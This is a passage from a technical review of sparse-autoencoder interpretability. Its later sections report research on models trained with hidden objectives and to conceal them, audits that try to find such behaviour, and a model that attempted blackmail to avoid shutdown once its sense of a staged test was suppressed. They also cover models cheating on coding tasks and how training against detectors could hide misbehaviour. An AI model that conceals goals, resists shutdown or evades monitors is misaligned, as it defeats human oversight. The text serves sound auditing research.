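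These synthetic activations contained no dense structure or noise, and the dictionaries were large enough to hold every feature, but the SAEs missed 29% of the variance in the more realistic setting. A large residue can therefore result from training alone. Real activations may be easier to decompose, however. The number of features present in the synthetic activations was a fifth of the number of dimensions, while an L0 of 60 in Gemma 2 2B is less than 3% of its 2,304 dimensions.

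Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted what training could change, using real activations mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for its encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. The table shows the paper's summary scores.

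| Measure | Restricted versions | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The reconstruction score seems to come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move these latents far towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues think ordinary SAEs may train this way too, with small changes to their random starting directions that reduce the error without giving the latents much new meaning.

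The results are good evidence that the standard scores can't distinguish a faithful dictionary from a partly random one. Interpretable latents may also be less informative about the model than they appear. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a latent's effect on the model's output is rarely consistent across contexts.

If a dictionary can reduce its error without finding the model's features, the shrinking term in the scaling law may partly reflect more flexible fitting, and the constant may include error from features that the dictionary had room for but failed to learn. Scaling curves would be more informative when compared with curves for restricted dictionaries of the same sizes.

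### What a fitted constant can show

An unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, so the constant only describes how the error behaves over the sizes researchers have tested. For the GPT-4 SAEs, bringing the shrinking term down to 0.01 at $k=128$ would take about 36 billion latents, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest dictionary in the study, and nobody has tested whether the constant holds at that size.

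A very slow decline would be hard to distinguish from a constant. If the constant term in the formula fell as $n^{-0.02}$, it would drop by only 9% between 131,072 and 16.8 million latents, and a slightly different exponent on the other term could probably hide the change. Halving it would take about $10^{15}$ times as many latents. A decline this slow would be as much of an obstacle as a true constant to explaining a model with a dictionary that people can train and read.

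A constant also depends on choices such as the sparsity level, SAE design, layer and training text. With those fixed, it is reasonable evidence that adding latents alone won't remove most of the residue. It is weak evidence about the cause, because dense signals, very rare features and poor training can all produce a similar curve.

The amount of dense structure is harder still to estimate. Engels and colleagues calculate it as the difference between two extrapolated levels, so an error in either changes the answer. They also fit a horizontal line to the nonlinear error based on the middle layers, but in other layers that error seems to keep falling as dictionaries grow. The estimate would be more convincing if researchers could remove the dense part directly, for example by giving it its own place in the dictionary, and then show that the constant shrank.

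## Do dictionaries with an explicit dense part explain more?

Dictionaries with a dense part sometimes fit a model better, but researchers have explained little of what the dense part contains. The idea is to stop using sparse latents for content that is present on every token, and to give that content a term of its own. A hybrid decomposition of this kind has the general form

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + U c + e.$$

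As before, $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the strengths and directions of the sparse latents. The vector $c$ holds $r$ numbers that can all be non-zero on every token, the $r$ columns of $U$ are the directions they scale, and $e$ is the error. The term $Uc$ is low-rank, meaning it stays within the same $r$-dimensional subspace for any text. An ordinary SAE has $r = 0$.

### How much budget a dense part frees

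Suppose a model represents 10 variables on every token and an SAE can use 60 latents per token. Each variable needs an antipodal pair of latents, one of which fires on almost every token, so the variables take up 10 of the 60 active latents. With a dense part of rank 10, 60 latents can represent sparse features instead of 50. The saving in dictionary size is negligible, since ten pairs are only 20 latents.

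The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how much the freed latents reduce the error. With 131,072 latents, raising the number of active ones from 50 to 60 lowers the error from 0.390 to 0.378, about 3%. This gain disappears if the ten dense numbers count as active latents, because an SAE with 70 active latents would use 10 for the variables and 60 for everything else, as the hybrid does.

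A dense part helps more when the dense signal has more dimensions than the SAE has active latents available to represent it. For a signal made of 100 independent Gaussian variables, ten active latents keep about 44% of the variance, while a dense part of rank 100 keeps all of it. But fitting a dense part identifies only the subspace, not the variables inside it.

### When can the two parts be told apart?

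Statisticians studied a simpler version of this problem before language models existed. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, asked when one can recover a low-rank matrix $L_0$ and a sparse matrix $S_0$ from their sum $M$. One of their examples is surveillance video, with each frame as a column of $M$. The background hardly changes from frame to frame, so it forms a low-rank matrix, while people walking past change only a few pixels. Their method solves

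$$\min_{L,S}\; \|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$. Penalising it favours a low rank, much as penalising the L1 norm favours sparsity.

For an $n \times n$ matrix, Candès and colleagues prove that $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ recovers both parts exactly, with probability very close to 1, if

$$\text{rank}(L_0) \le \frac{\rho_r\, n}{\mu (\log n)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad m \le \rho_s\, n^2.$$

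Here $m$ is the number of non-zero entries in $S_0$, and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are constants. The number $\mu$ is large when the singular vectors of $L_0$ concentrate on a few entries. The result needs two conditions:

- **The low-rank part is not itself sparse.** A matrix with a one in the corner and zeros everywhere else is both sparse and low-rank, so no method could tell which part it belongs to.
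- **The non-zero entries of the sparse part lie at random positions.** If they all fell in one column, the sparse part would also be low-rank, and it could cancel a column of $L_0$.

Real data also contain small errors everywhere. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) cites an extension to $M = L_0 + S_0 + N$, where $N$ is small dense noise. This has the same three parts as a hybrid decomposition.

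Language model activations can violate both conditions. A massive activation has nearly the same direction in every text and occupies a few coordinates on one or two tokens, so it is both low-rank and sparse. A dense latent fires on many tokens, but its contribution always lies along one direction, so it could go in either the low-rank or the sparse part. The theorem also takes the coordinates in which $S_0$ is sparse as given, whereas an SAE has to learn its directions from the same data.

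The training objective therefore determines the boundary between the dense and sparse parts. If the objective doesn't penalize the dense part, training will use it for anything that lowers the error, including rare sparse features. An SAE with an unrestricted linear path from its input to its output could copy the activation, which would give zero error without explaining anything. A useful design has to restrict what the dense part can do.

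### A linear path beside a transcoder

Transcoders have a natural restriction, because they must predict an MLP's output and copying the input doesn't achieve that. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to a TopK transcoder and called the result a skip transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2.$$

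The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ applies the same linear map to every token. Both $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $W_2$ start at zero, and $b_2$ starts at the MLP's average output.

The argument for the skip path is that it removes a limit on rank. An MLP with ReLU neurons acts as a single linear map within each region of its input space, and these maps have fairly high rank. Without the skip path, a transcoder with 32 active latents can only apply a map of rank 32 or less. The path itself is not low-rank, and for Gemma 2 2B, $W_{\text{skip}}$ would have about 5.3 million entries.

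The table shows how much the next-token loss rose when Paulo and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's reconstruction.

| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | not tested | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
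| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Only the results for Pythia-160M separate the effect of the skip path from the effect of using a transcoder instead of an SAE. In that model, the path cut the unexplained variance by between 24% and 51% in layers 2 to 10, and interpretability scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. How much the path improved the loss is less certain, because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that training was noisy. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) later adopted skip transcoders because plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less well, and the path fixes this.

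The path doesn't seem to replace dense latents. If these latents mostly represented linear functions of the input, the path could represent those functions instead, and dense latents should become rarer. But Paulo and colleagues' plots show similar densities for transcoders with and without the path. The path may mainly capture structure that the sparse latents had left in the error.

Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis of the skip path for future work and suggested starting with the singular value decomposition of $W_{\text{skip}}$. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which uses the same design, also postpones this analysis.

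The path is at least easy to trace. If an earlier latent has strength $f_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, and a later latent has encoder direction $e_i$, the direct influence through the path is

$$f_j \,\left(e_i \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_j\right).$$

The term in brackets is the same for every input, so a circuit graph could include the path without an error node. The graph would show which latents influence each other through the path, but not what the MLP is doing when it applies this map.

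### A dense part predicted from earlier tokens

Building an SAE's dense part only from earlier tokens is one way to stop it from copying the activation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) motivate this in *Priors in Time* with two measurements. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation lay in the span of the previous 500 tokens' activations, and activations filled more dimensions later in the text. Using the standard SAE loss amounts to assuming that tokens are independent and that about the same number of latents are active throughout.

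Their method, temporal feature analysis, has four steps:

1. An encoder turns the activations of the current and earlier tokens into codes over a shared dictionary $D$.
2. An attention module compares the current token with the earlier ones and averages the earlier codes into a predicted code $z_p$, which can be dense.
3. The method subtracts $D z_p$ from the current activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse step, which gives the novel code $z_n$.
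4. The reconstruction is $D(z_p + z_n)$. Only $z_n$ has to be sparse.

On Gemma 2 2B, the predicted and novel parts together explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE. The figures were nearly equal for stories (73% and 72%) and code (75% for both). The predicted part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance alone, compared with 64–66% for the novel part. This makes sense if much of the predicted part is nearly constant, because a constant adds length but explains no variance.

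The predicted code contains recognisable information. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Predicted codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while the codes of ordinary SAEs showed little of this pattern. They also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Grouping words by the similarity of their predicted codes gave the correct reading, while SAE codes suggested the misleading one.

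These results show that the predicted code as a whole separates events. They don't show which numbers in the code represent which event, or whether the model uses the distinction.

### How many entries does a person have to read?

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise this design for relying on a code with thousands of entries. Their alternative keeps a single sparse code and gives each latent a memory. If latent $j$ fires with strength $a_j^{(t)}$ on token $t$, its state is

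$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)},$$

and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training learns a separate $\lambda_j$ for each latent. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a single firing of strength 10 gives a state of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. On average, about 20 latents fire on a token, but around 500 have a non-zero state.

To compare the designs, Luo and colleagues kept only the entries that contribute most to each reconstruction and measured the share of variance those entries explained.

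| Entries kept per token | Ordinary SAE | Persistent SAE | Temporal feature analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| 20 | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.238 |
| 320 | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.703 |
| All | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.913 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| 20 | 0.717 | 0.689 | 0.294 |
| 320 | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.369 |
| All | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.623 |

Temporal feature analysis uses about 2,700 non-zero entries per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. When limited to 20 entries, it loses about three quarters of its explained variance on Pythia and half on Gemma, which makes its code very hard to read one entry at a time.

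The test is less fair to the dense part as a whole. The predicted code's entries can be negative and their directions overlap, so large entries may partly cancel, and deleting the smaller ones can disrupt that cancellation. Even a signal with only ten dimensions could have thousands of non-zero entries when written in a dictionary of 16,384 directions. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many numbers the predicted part would need in a basis of its own. In the earlier *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues argue that the geometry of many entries together may be the right unit for describing what a model computes. If so, reading the largest entries is the wrong way to use the code.

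The two studies also report conflicting results for the full code. Lubana and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, while Luo and colleagues found that the same method explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for an ordinary SAE. The groups studied different layers (15 and 12), and each compared its own method with a rival or a baseline, so an independent comparison would help.

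Luo and colleagues also object to the size of temporal feature analysis, and this objection is harder to answer. Their version needed an attention module with about 1.07 billion parameters, more than six times as many as all of Pythia-160M. Even if the predicted code were easy to understand, the module that produces it would be another large network to explain.

Persistent SAEs mostly avoid these problems, but they don't explain more variance than ordinary SAEs. They are useful because they sort latents by how long their information lasts. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear classifier given only the 1% of latents with the highest $\lambda_j$ scored 0.80 at identifying the subject of exam questions, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.83 with the whole dictionary and 0.56 with a random 1% of latents. But these slow latents had lower automated interpretability scores than the fast ones (0.79 versus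 0.89).

Their memory is also shorter than the name suggests. The highest $\lambda_j$ among the published examples for Gemma 2 2B is about 0.92, so that latent's state halves in about eight tokens unless it fires again. Such latents can follow a subject for hundreds of tokens only if they keep firing, which means the language model's activations still contain the information.

### A dense part carried over from an earlier layer

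Much of a layer's activation is content that earlier layers have already written to the residual stream. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this content before training. They fit a linear map with a bias from one selected layer to the next,

$$h^{(m+1)} = A_m h^{(m)} + c_m + r^{(m+1)},$$

and train the later SAE only on the remainder $r^{(m+1)}$. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the output of the later SAE. They call the result a residualised SAE.

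On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, residualised SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones (78–86% compared with 82–90%). But they preserved the model's predictions better when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers and computed each reconstruction from the original activations. With 320 active latents, their loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model. When errors could build up from layer to layer, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents and residualised ones did better with 160 or more. On Gemma 2 9B, also with errors building up, residualised SAEs roughly halved the rise in loss, from 1.59–2.37 to 0.74–1.09.

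These losses are still large, but they show that a dictionary can preserve more of the model's behaviour while explaining less variance. However, on Pythia, residualised SAEs usually did worse on a test that switches off latents to remove an irrelevant attribute while keeping the useful information.

The dense part of a residualised SAE is easier to account for than those of skip transcoders and temporal feature analysis. Those two methods apply their dense paths to real activations, so content that no latent represents can pass through. At test time, a residualised SAE applies its map to a sum of latents from an earlier layer, so anything that layer's dictionary doesn't represent stays missing unless the later SAE recovers it. However, the map itself is unexplained, and between two selected layers of Pythia, a single matrix summarises six layers of attention and MLPs.

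Engels and colleagues found a related effect in the nonlinear part of the SAE error. A linear map from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the model reduced this error more than a better encoder did. Some of the error at one layer may therefore be content that dictionaries elsewhere in the model already describe.

### Dense groups inside a sparse dictionary

In the subspace-aware dictionaries of Dalili and Mahdavi, each unit is a group of directions that span a small subspace, and the directions within a group can be active together. A penalty on the nuclear norm, which Candès and colleagues also minimise, shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need. Ten variables that are present on every token could share one group and count as one active unit instead of ten.

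Dalili and Mahdavi also show why an SAE with an L1 penalty learns more than ten directions in this case. Suppose a feature has two dimensions with values 1 and 1 on some token, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the latents' strengths. With one latent for each dimension, the best strengths are 0.8 and 0.8, which give a loss of $0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36$. With a single latent along the diagonal, the best strength is about 1.21, which gives a loss of $0.02 + 0.24 = 0.26$. Adding the diagonal latent therefore lowers the loss, although the first two already span the plane. Limiting the number of active groups, instead of penalizing strengths, removes this incentive to split a feature.

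Whether a group explains its content depends on its size. A person can plot a group of two or three dimensions, such as the ring of months, but a group of ten dimensions that is active on every token is equivalent to the term $Uc$.

### Testing whether the residue has only been renamed

Moving content from the error term to a dense term lowers the error whether or not anyone understands the content, so reconstruction scores can't show that a dense part explains anything. A more direct test would replace the dense part with what its explanation predicts. It needs three measurements of the next-token loss on new text, with the sparse part unchanged each time:

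- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$, with the dense part fixed at its average;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$, with the real dense part;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, with a dense part computed only from the explanation, such as a rule based on the distance from the last period.

The explained share is then

$$Q = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}}.$$

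If the three losses were 2.60, 2.40 and 2.45, $Q$ would be 0.75. A value near 1 would mean the explanation accounts for what the dense part contributes to the model's predictions, and a value near 0 would mean the dense part is still unexplained residue under a new label. A person has to be able to state and check the explanation, because otherwise the attention module in temporal feature analysis would count as a perfect explanation of its own output.

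Measuring the rank of the dense part first would show whether explaining it is realistic. For a skip transcoder, one could keep only the largest singular values of $W_{\text{skip}}$ and see how quickly the loss rises. For temporal feature analysis, one could reduce $D z_p$ to its main directions, which would also show whether Luo and colleagues' result reflects a high-dimensional signal or a low-dimensional one written inefficiently. If ten directions give most of the benefit, naming them is manageable, but if it takes hundreds, the dense part is probably as hard to explain as the error was.

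Like the linear error, a dense part may contain sparse features that the dictionary was too small to learn. Enlarging the dictionary would help separate them from dense signals. Any content that moves into the sparse latents as the dictionary grows was not dense, and if a dense part of fixed rank keeps its share of the variance, its content probably is dense. The same experiment would show whether a dense part lowers the constant term in the scaling law. We can't tell from the existing studies, because Luo and colleagues and Poduval and colleagues each used one dictionary size, and Paulo and colleagues compared three sizes, up to 131,072 latents, without testing where the error levels off.

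The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B would be a good place to start, because Sun and colleagues have identified candidate signals there, such as position, meaningful words and topic. A researcher could build a dense part from those signals alone and compare it with a fitted dense part of the same rank. The difference in loss would measure how much of the dense structure is still unidentified.

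## Could safety-relevant computation sit in the residue?

It could, and researchers have traced at least one safety-relevant decision, a refusal, back to the part of a model that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The worry behind the question has three premises:

1. Audits that rely on a sparse dictionary read its latents and ignore its error.
2. The part that the dictionary leaves out affects what the model does.
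3. Nothing guarantees that harmful computation is sparse, or that a dictionary will learn it if it is.

If all three hold, an auditor can find nothing wrong in a model's latents even though something is wrong with the model. This limits what a clean audit can show, but an auditor who finds a latent for deception and confirms its effect by changing it has still learned something, no matter how much the dictionary misses.

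Leaving out the error makes a model's predictions worse, which is good evidence that the residue affects behaviour. The size of the error is also a poor guide to how well an auditor can predict behaviour from the latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B to test whether the effects of changing single latents predict the effect of changing several together. Across three tasks, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on a prompt was almost uncorrelated with how often the prediction had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.01). A direct measure of how far the single effects failed to add up correlated better with the rate of wrong signs (0.27 to 0.43).

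### A refusal with no traceable cause

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that asked it to put the letters "B O M B" together and explain how to make one. They had chosen the prompt as a baseline for another experiment and expected an ordinary refusal.

When the model refuses a plain request of this kind, latents for making a bomb drive the refusal. In this case, Chen and Lindsey found no such latents in the graph, and the word "make" had little influence. A latent for "bomb" promoted several latents for harmful requests, but it fires more strongly on the question "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answers, so it can't explain the refusal on its own. When they set that latent aside and traced backwards from the earliest harmful-request latents, they found mostly error nodes.

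The graph still led to the discovery that the spelling made the model more cautious than it was with ordinary questions. If "make" hardly mattered, replacing it with "detect" should change nothing, and the model did refuse this harmless version too. The refusal's first sentence even implied that the user wanted to create a weapon. The model also refused the short question "How do I detect a B O M B?" Prompting confirmed the extra caution without any interpretability tools.

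The graph could not show why. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out word resembles disguised requests that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no latent for obscured text to support this. One missing latent of that kind might account for most of the gap, so the case doesn't show that the computation was dense. Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a scrambled request, which also began in error nodes. Safety work often concerns unusual inputs, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text may fit those worst.

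### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Error nodes show that something is missing but not what it is. A more specific test is to choose a property that matters for safety and measure how much of it the reconstruction preserves. Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent, which is present when a user asks for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, was trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a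 randomly chosen harmless one.

| What the probe reads | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction from an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranks about one pair in twenty wrongly when it uses the Gemma Scope reconstruction, compared with about one in a thousand when it uses the full activation. The difference is barely visible on familiar prompts, so an ordinary test set would not reveal it.

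Probes that used only a few latents did worse. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents could fit them and classify similar new ones, but transferred distinctly worse to the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected these probes to transfer better, because a probe built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental cues. They report that Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

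### When a probe finds what the dictionary misses

A probe with weights $w$ gives an activation the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e,$$

where $e$ is again the dictionary's error. The probe can beat the latents for several reasons.

A safety-relevant signal may be spread thinly across many latents. Suppose harmful prompts raise each of 100 independent latents by 0.3 standard deviations. If the latents are normally distributed, a single latent separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.58, the sum of 20 with 0.83, and the sum of all 100 with 0.98. The dictionary then contains the information, but no single latent could accurately be labelled "harmful intent", and an auditor who reads latents one at a time would miss it.

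The signal may also be in $w \cdot e$. Probes on the reconstruction could use every latent and still lost accuracy, which is evidence of this. But the SAE may also distort unfamiliar prompts more than familiar ones, which would lower a probe's accuracy even if the SAE had discarded nothing specific to harmful intent.

Finally, the model may have no single representation of harmful intent. A probe learns from labels, so it can combine many cues that the model never combines. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no latent for the concept. Smith and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that latents may be missing or poorly learned. They guess that several causes contribute. They also note that what counts as "harmful" depends partly on the labeller's judgement.

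Their comparison understates one benefit of the latents, which is that they can reveal misleading cues in the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this cue and others like it before training any probe, which probably helped the linear probe too.

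### Sparse probes on a hundred tasks

Harmful intent may not be a representative concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all trained on the full activations. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

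The SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. It gave no meaningful improvement with few training examples or unbalanced classes, and it did no better than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

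An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE probes that read the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues traced at least part of the advantage to weak baselines. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could read the whole prompt too.

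One result favours the dictionary. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset. The researchers took a majority vote of three language models and concluded that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the corrected labels much better than logistic regression did.

When a probe on latents loses to a baseline, that doesn't show that the missing information is in the residue. A probe on the full activation has access to everything the latents do, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a small advantage. A latent that predicts a failure also doesn't necessarily cause it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in two small Gemma 3 models that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice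 questions. After they screened out latents that tracked question format, changing the remaining ones shifted the answer scores more than changing random latents did. But the answer rarely changed, and the direction of the effect varied with the prompt's wording and the order of the options.

If people can label a harm, it matters little whether its signal is in the latents or the residue, since a linear probe can detect it in either. The dictionary is supposed to help with harms that nobody thought to label, but it can miss those whose signal is in the residue. Audits of models with planted behaviours are the closest available test of this problem.

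### Audits that look for a planted behaviour

In a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had fixed biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and hide this. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes how auditors in such studies look for the root cause using behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. In Marks's study, sparse latents helped the auditors find the planted objective. Smith and colleagues, who were scaling back their own SAE research, said they were still excited about using SAEs for this kind of investigation.

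The result shows that a concealed objective can leave readable traces in the sparse part. But it may apply better to planted objectives than to ones that arise by accident. The researchers taught the model about the biases partly through synthetic documents that described them, and a concept that the training text names repeatedly is a good candidate for its own direction.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested how much the training method affects whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents about it and others from example conversations, and all were then trained not to admit it. The investigator, itself a language model, had ordinary chat access and at most one extra tool.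 It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With chat access alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and with the strongest of these the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs. Tools that read or change the model's internal state raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, but made little difference on models trained on conversations. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

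This is weaker evidence about the residue than it may seem. The SAE tool showed the investigator the 50 strongest latents at each token, at one layer, on 50 generic prompts, and dropped every position where the latents had no common theme. A behaviour that never arises on generic prompts would not show up in the latents or in the error. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better than chat access alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They read the full activation, including whatever an SAE would miss, but they also answer in sentences, which an investigator may find easier to use than a list of latents.

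The success rates give a rough sense of how much a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the investigator never raises a false alarm. A clean result from the best tool lowers the probability from 10% to 4.5%, while a clean result from chat access alone lowers it to 6.7%. If one hidden behaviour in five left traces only in the residue, no tool that reads only the latents could lower it below 2.2%.

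Some safety-related properties have sparse latents. *SAFER* (2025) searches for them in a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. The method selects latents whose activation differs between preferred and rejected answers, keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety, and tests them by altering the training data. But comparing answers this way can also select latents that respond to typical wording, as Ma and colleagues found for reasoning.

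### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which approaches the problem from the output side. The researchers asked which internal directions make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

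the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ on the final residual stream at $t$ or any later token $t'$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the set of sparse sums of these directions the J-space, usually with at most 25 active at once.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. The vector for a typical concept has only 6–7% of its variance there, but that share controls whether the model can report the concept. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping the J-space parts of the two vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other parts, scaled to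 the same size.

The objective that Marks and colleagues had planted was also visible in the J-space. Just before the model answered ordinary questions, including simple multiplication, the words "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 strongest readings. They never appeared in a model trained without the objective. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but never tried. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on a readable judgement that the scenario was staged.

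The J-space leaves out more than nine tenths of the variance in a model's activity, while SAEs typically miss between a tenth and a third. The two remainders differ in kind, because SAE latents describe much of what lies outside the J-space, and those latents mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. Still, if 7% of a concept's variance can determine what a model reports, an SAE's error is large enough to contain something important.

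Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to other models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Among models with a gender bias, the bias was less visible through the J-space in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, it was more visible in the more accurate ones (0.49). What an auditor can read seems to depend on details of how the researchers planted the behaviour.

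### By accident or under pressure

Harmful computation, like any other computation, could be in the residue because it is rare in the dictionary's training text or spread over many dimensions. The harmful-intent probes and the "B O M B" graph are the best evidence for this. Rarity seems to explain only part of the probe result, because fine-tuning the SAE on chats recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar prompts.

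Training could also move safety-relevant computation into the residue. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever a detector based on a fixed dictionary raised an alarm. The penalty would fall whether the model stopped misbehaving or continued in a form that the dictionary reconstructs badly, and the training objective would not favour one outcome over the other. This is a reason to keep audit tools out of the training objective. A new dictionary trained on the changed model might find the computation again, unless the computation had become dense.

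There is only indirect evidence that safety-relevant computation sits in the residue. In *AuditBench*, tools that read internal states helped less on models trained more strongly against confessing. But that training penalised the models' outputs, not their activations, and these models may have been harder to investigate with any method. Anthropic's J-space study followed a model through several stages of training. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space on ordinary coding requests, and became more frequent after the model learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training then made them less frequent, although some of the misbehaviour remained. The word counts can't show whether the model became less deceptive or its deception became harder to read.

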